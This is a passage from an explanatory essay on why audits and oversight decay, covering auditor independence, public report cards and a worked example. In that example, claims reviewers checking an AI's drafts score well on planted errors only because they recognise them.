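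Of these remedies, changing how auditors are chosen and paid has the strongest experimental support. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For a randomly chosen group, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

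The experiment tested these changes together, so it can't show whether random assignment would work without the repeated measurements. Pollution also has a true value that a second person can measure. The same is usually true of a claim decision, but may not be true of a judgement about an applicant's potential. New auditors can grow comfortable too. In a study of thousands of factory inspections in global supply chains, Jodi Short and colleagues found that inspectors reported fewer violations at factories they had inspected before. An organization therefore needs to keep rotating its auditors and paying for repeat measurements, even after the first few show no problems.

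**Public results.** New York State began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery around 1990, and the rates fell quickly, but they fell at a similar pace in Massachusetts, which didn't publish them at the time. David Dranove and colleagues later found that report cards in New York and Pennsylvania led surgeons and hospitals to avoid the sickest patients, whose health suffered as a result. Published death rates can therefore improve because hospitals operate on healthier patients.

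Another problem under Local Law 144 is that employers can hide or overwrite the audits they publish. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the enforcement agency, which would keep them all, including old ones, on one public page. That would have made the missing 2024 reports obvious, but it wouldn't have improved an audit based on random scores, and companies might still post reports that nobody reads. An insurer that published its catch rate would also have a new reason to choose easy seeds, so someone outside the company should choose them.

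### When the claims office scores 99%

Seeded testing can decay like any other safeguard. Suppose the claims office has been planting 100 errors a week for two years. The challenger who ran the tests has left, and the software keeps drawing from the original stock of 260 errors. Each reviewer sees five a week and has now seen the whole stock about twice. The report to the board shows a catch rate of 99%, but the reviewers may simply be recognizing errors they have seen before.

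| Sign | Two years ago | Now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weekly catch rate on seeds | Around 70%, varying by up to about 9 points either way | 99%, almost without variation |
| Time spent on a seeded draft | About 4 minutes, like any other draft | 40 seconds, against 2 minutes for other drafts |
| Override rate on real drafts | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| New reviewers' catch rate on seeds | Close to their colleagues' | 60% |
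| Last change made because of a miss | The previous month | Nobody remembers |

New reviewers may score lower because they lack experience, so their scores are weak evidence on their own. The override rate is stronger evidence. Blind decisions still show that 2% of the AI's drafts are wrong, so reviewers who change 1.0% of drafts are catching at most half of the errors. They could catch 99% of planted errors only if those were far easier to spot than real errors, or already familiar to them.

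To find out, a new challenger plants 50 errors that nobody in the office has seen. Reviewers catch 24 of them, or 48%, so their true catch rate is probably between 35% and 61%.

The decay would have been much harder to see at an earlier stage. If reviewers recognize a share s of the seeds and catch the rest at their true rate c, then:

score = s + (1 − s) × c

With a true catch rate of 50%, recognizing 98% of the seeds produces a score of 99%, but recognizing 40% produces a score of 70%, the office's standard. As real review got worse and the seeds became more familiar, the score could have stayed at a reassuring 70% for months.

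New seeds are the obvious remedy, but the office needs a source for them. Its 100 blind decisions a week uncover about two real errors, enough to give each reviewer two new seeds a week instead of five. At 40 seeds a week in total, the office would need two or three weeks to measure the catch rate as precisely as it used to in one. It could write additional errors, but someone would have to vet them, and that work is easy to cut from a budget when the score is 99%. The challenger should therefore have a standing rule that if the score stays above 90% for a month, the office replaces the seeds before anyone reports the score to the board.
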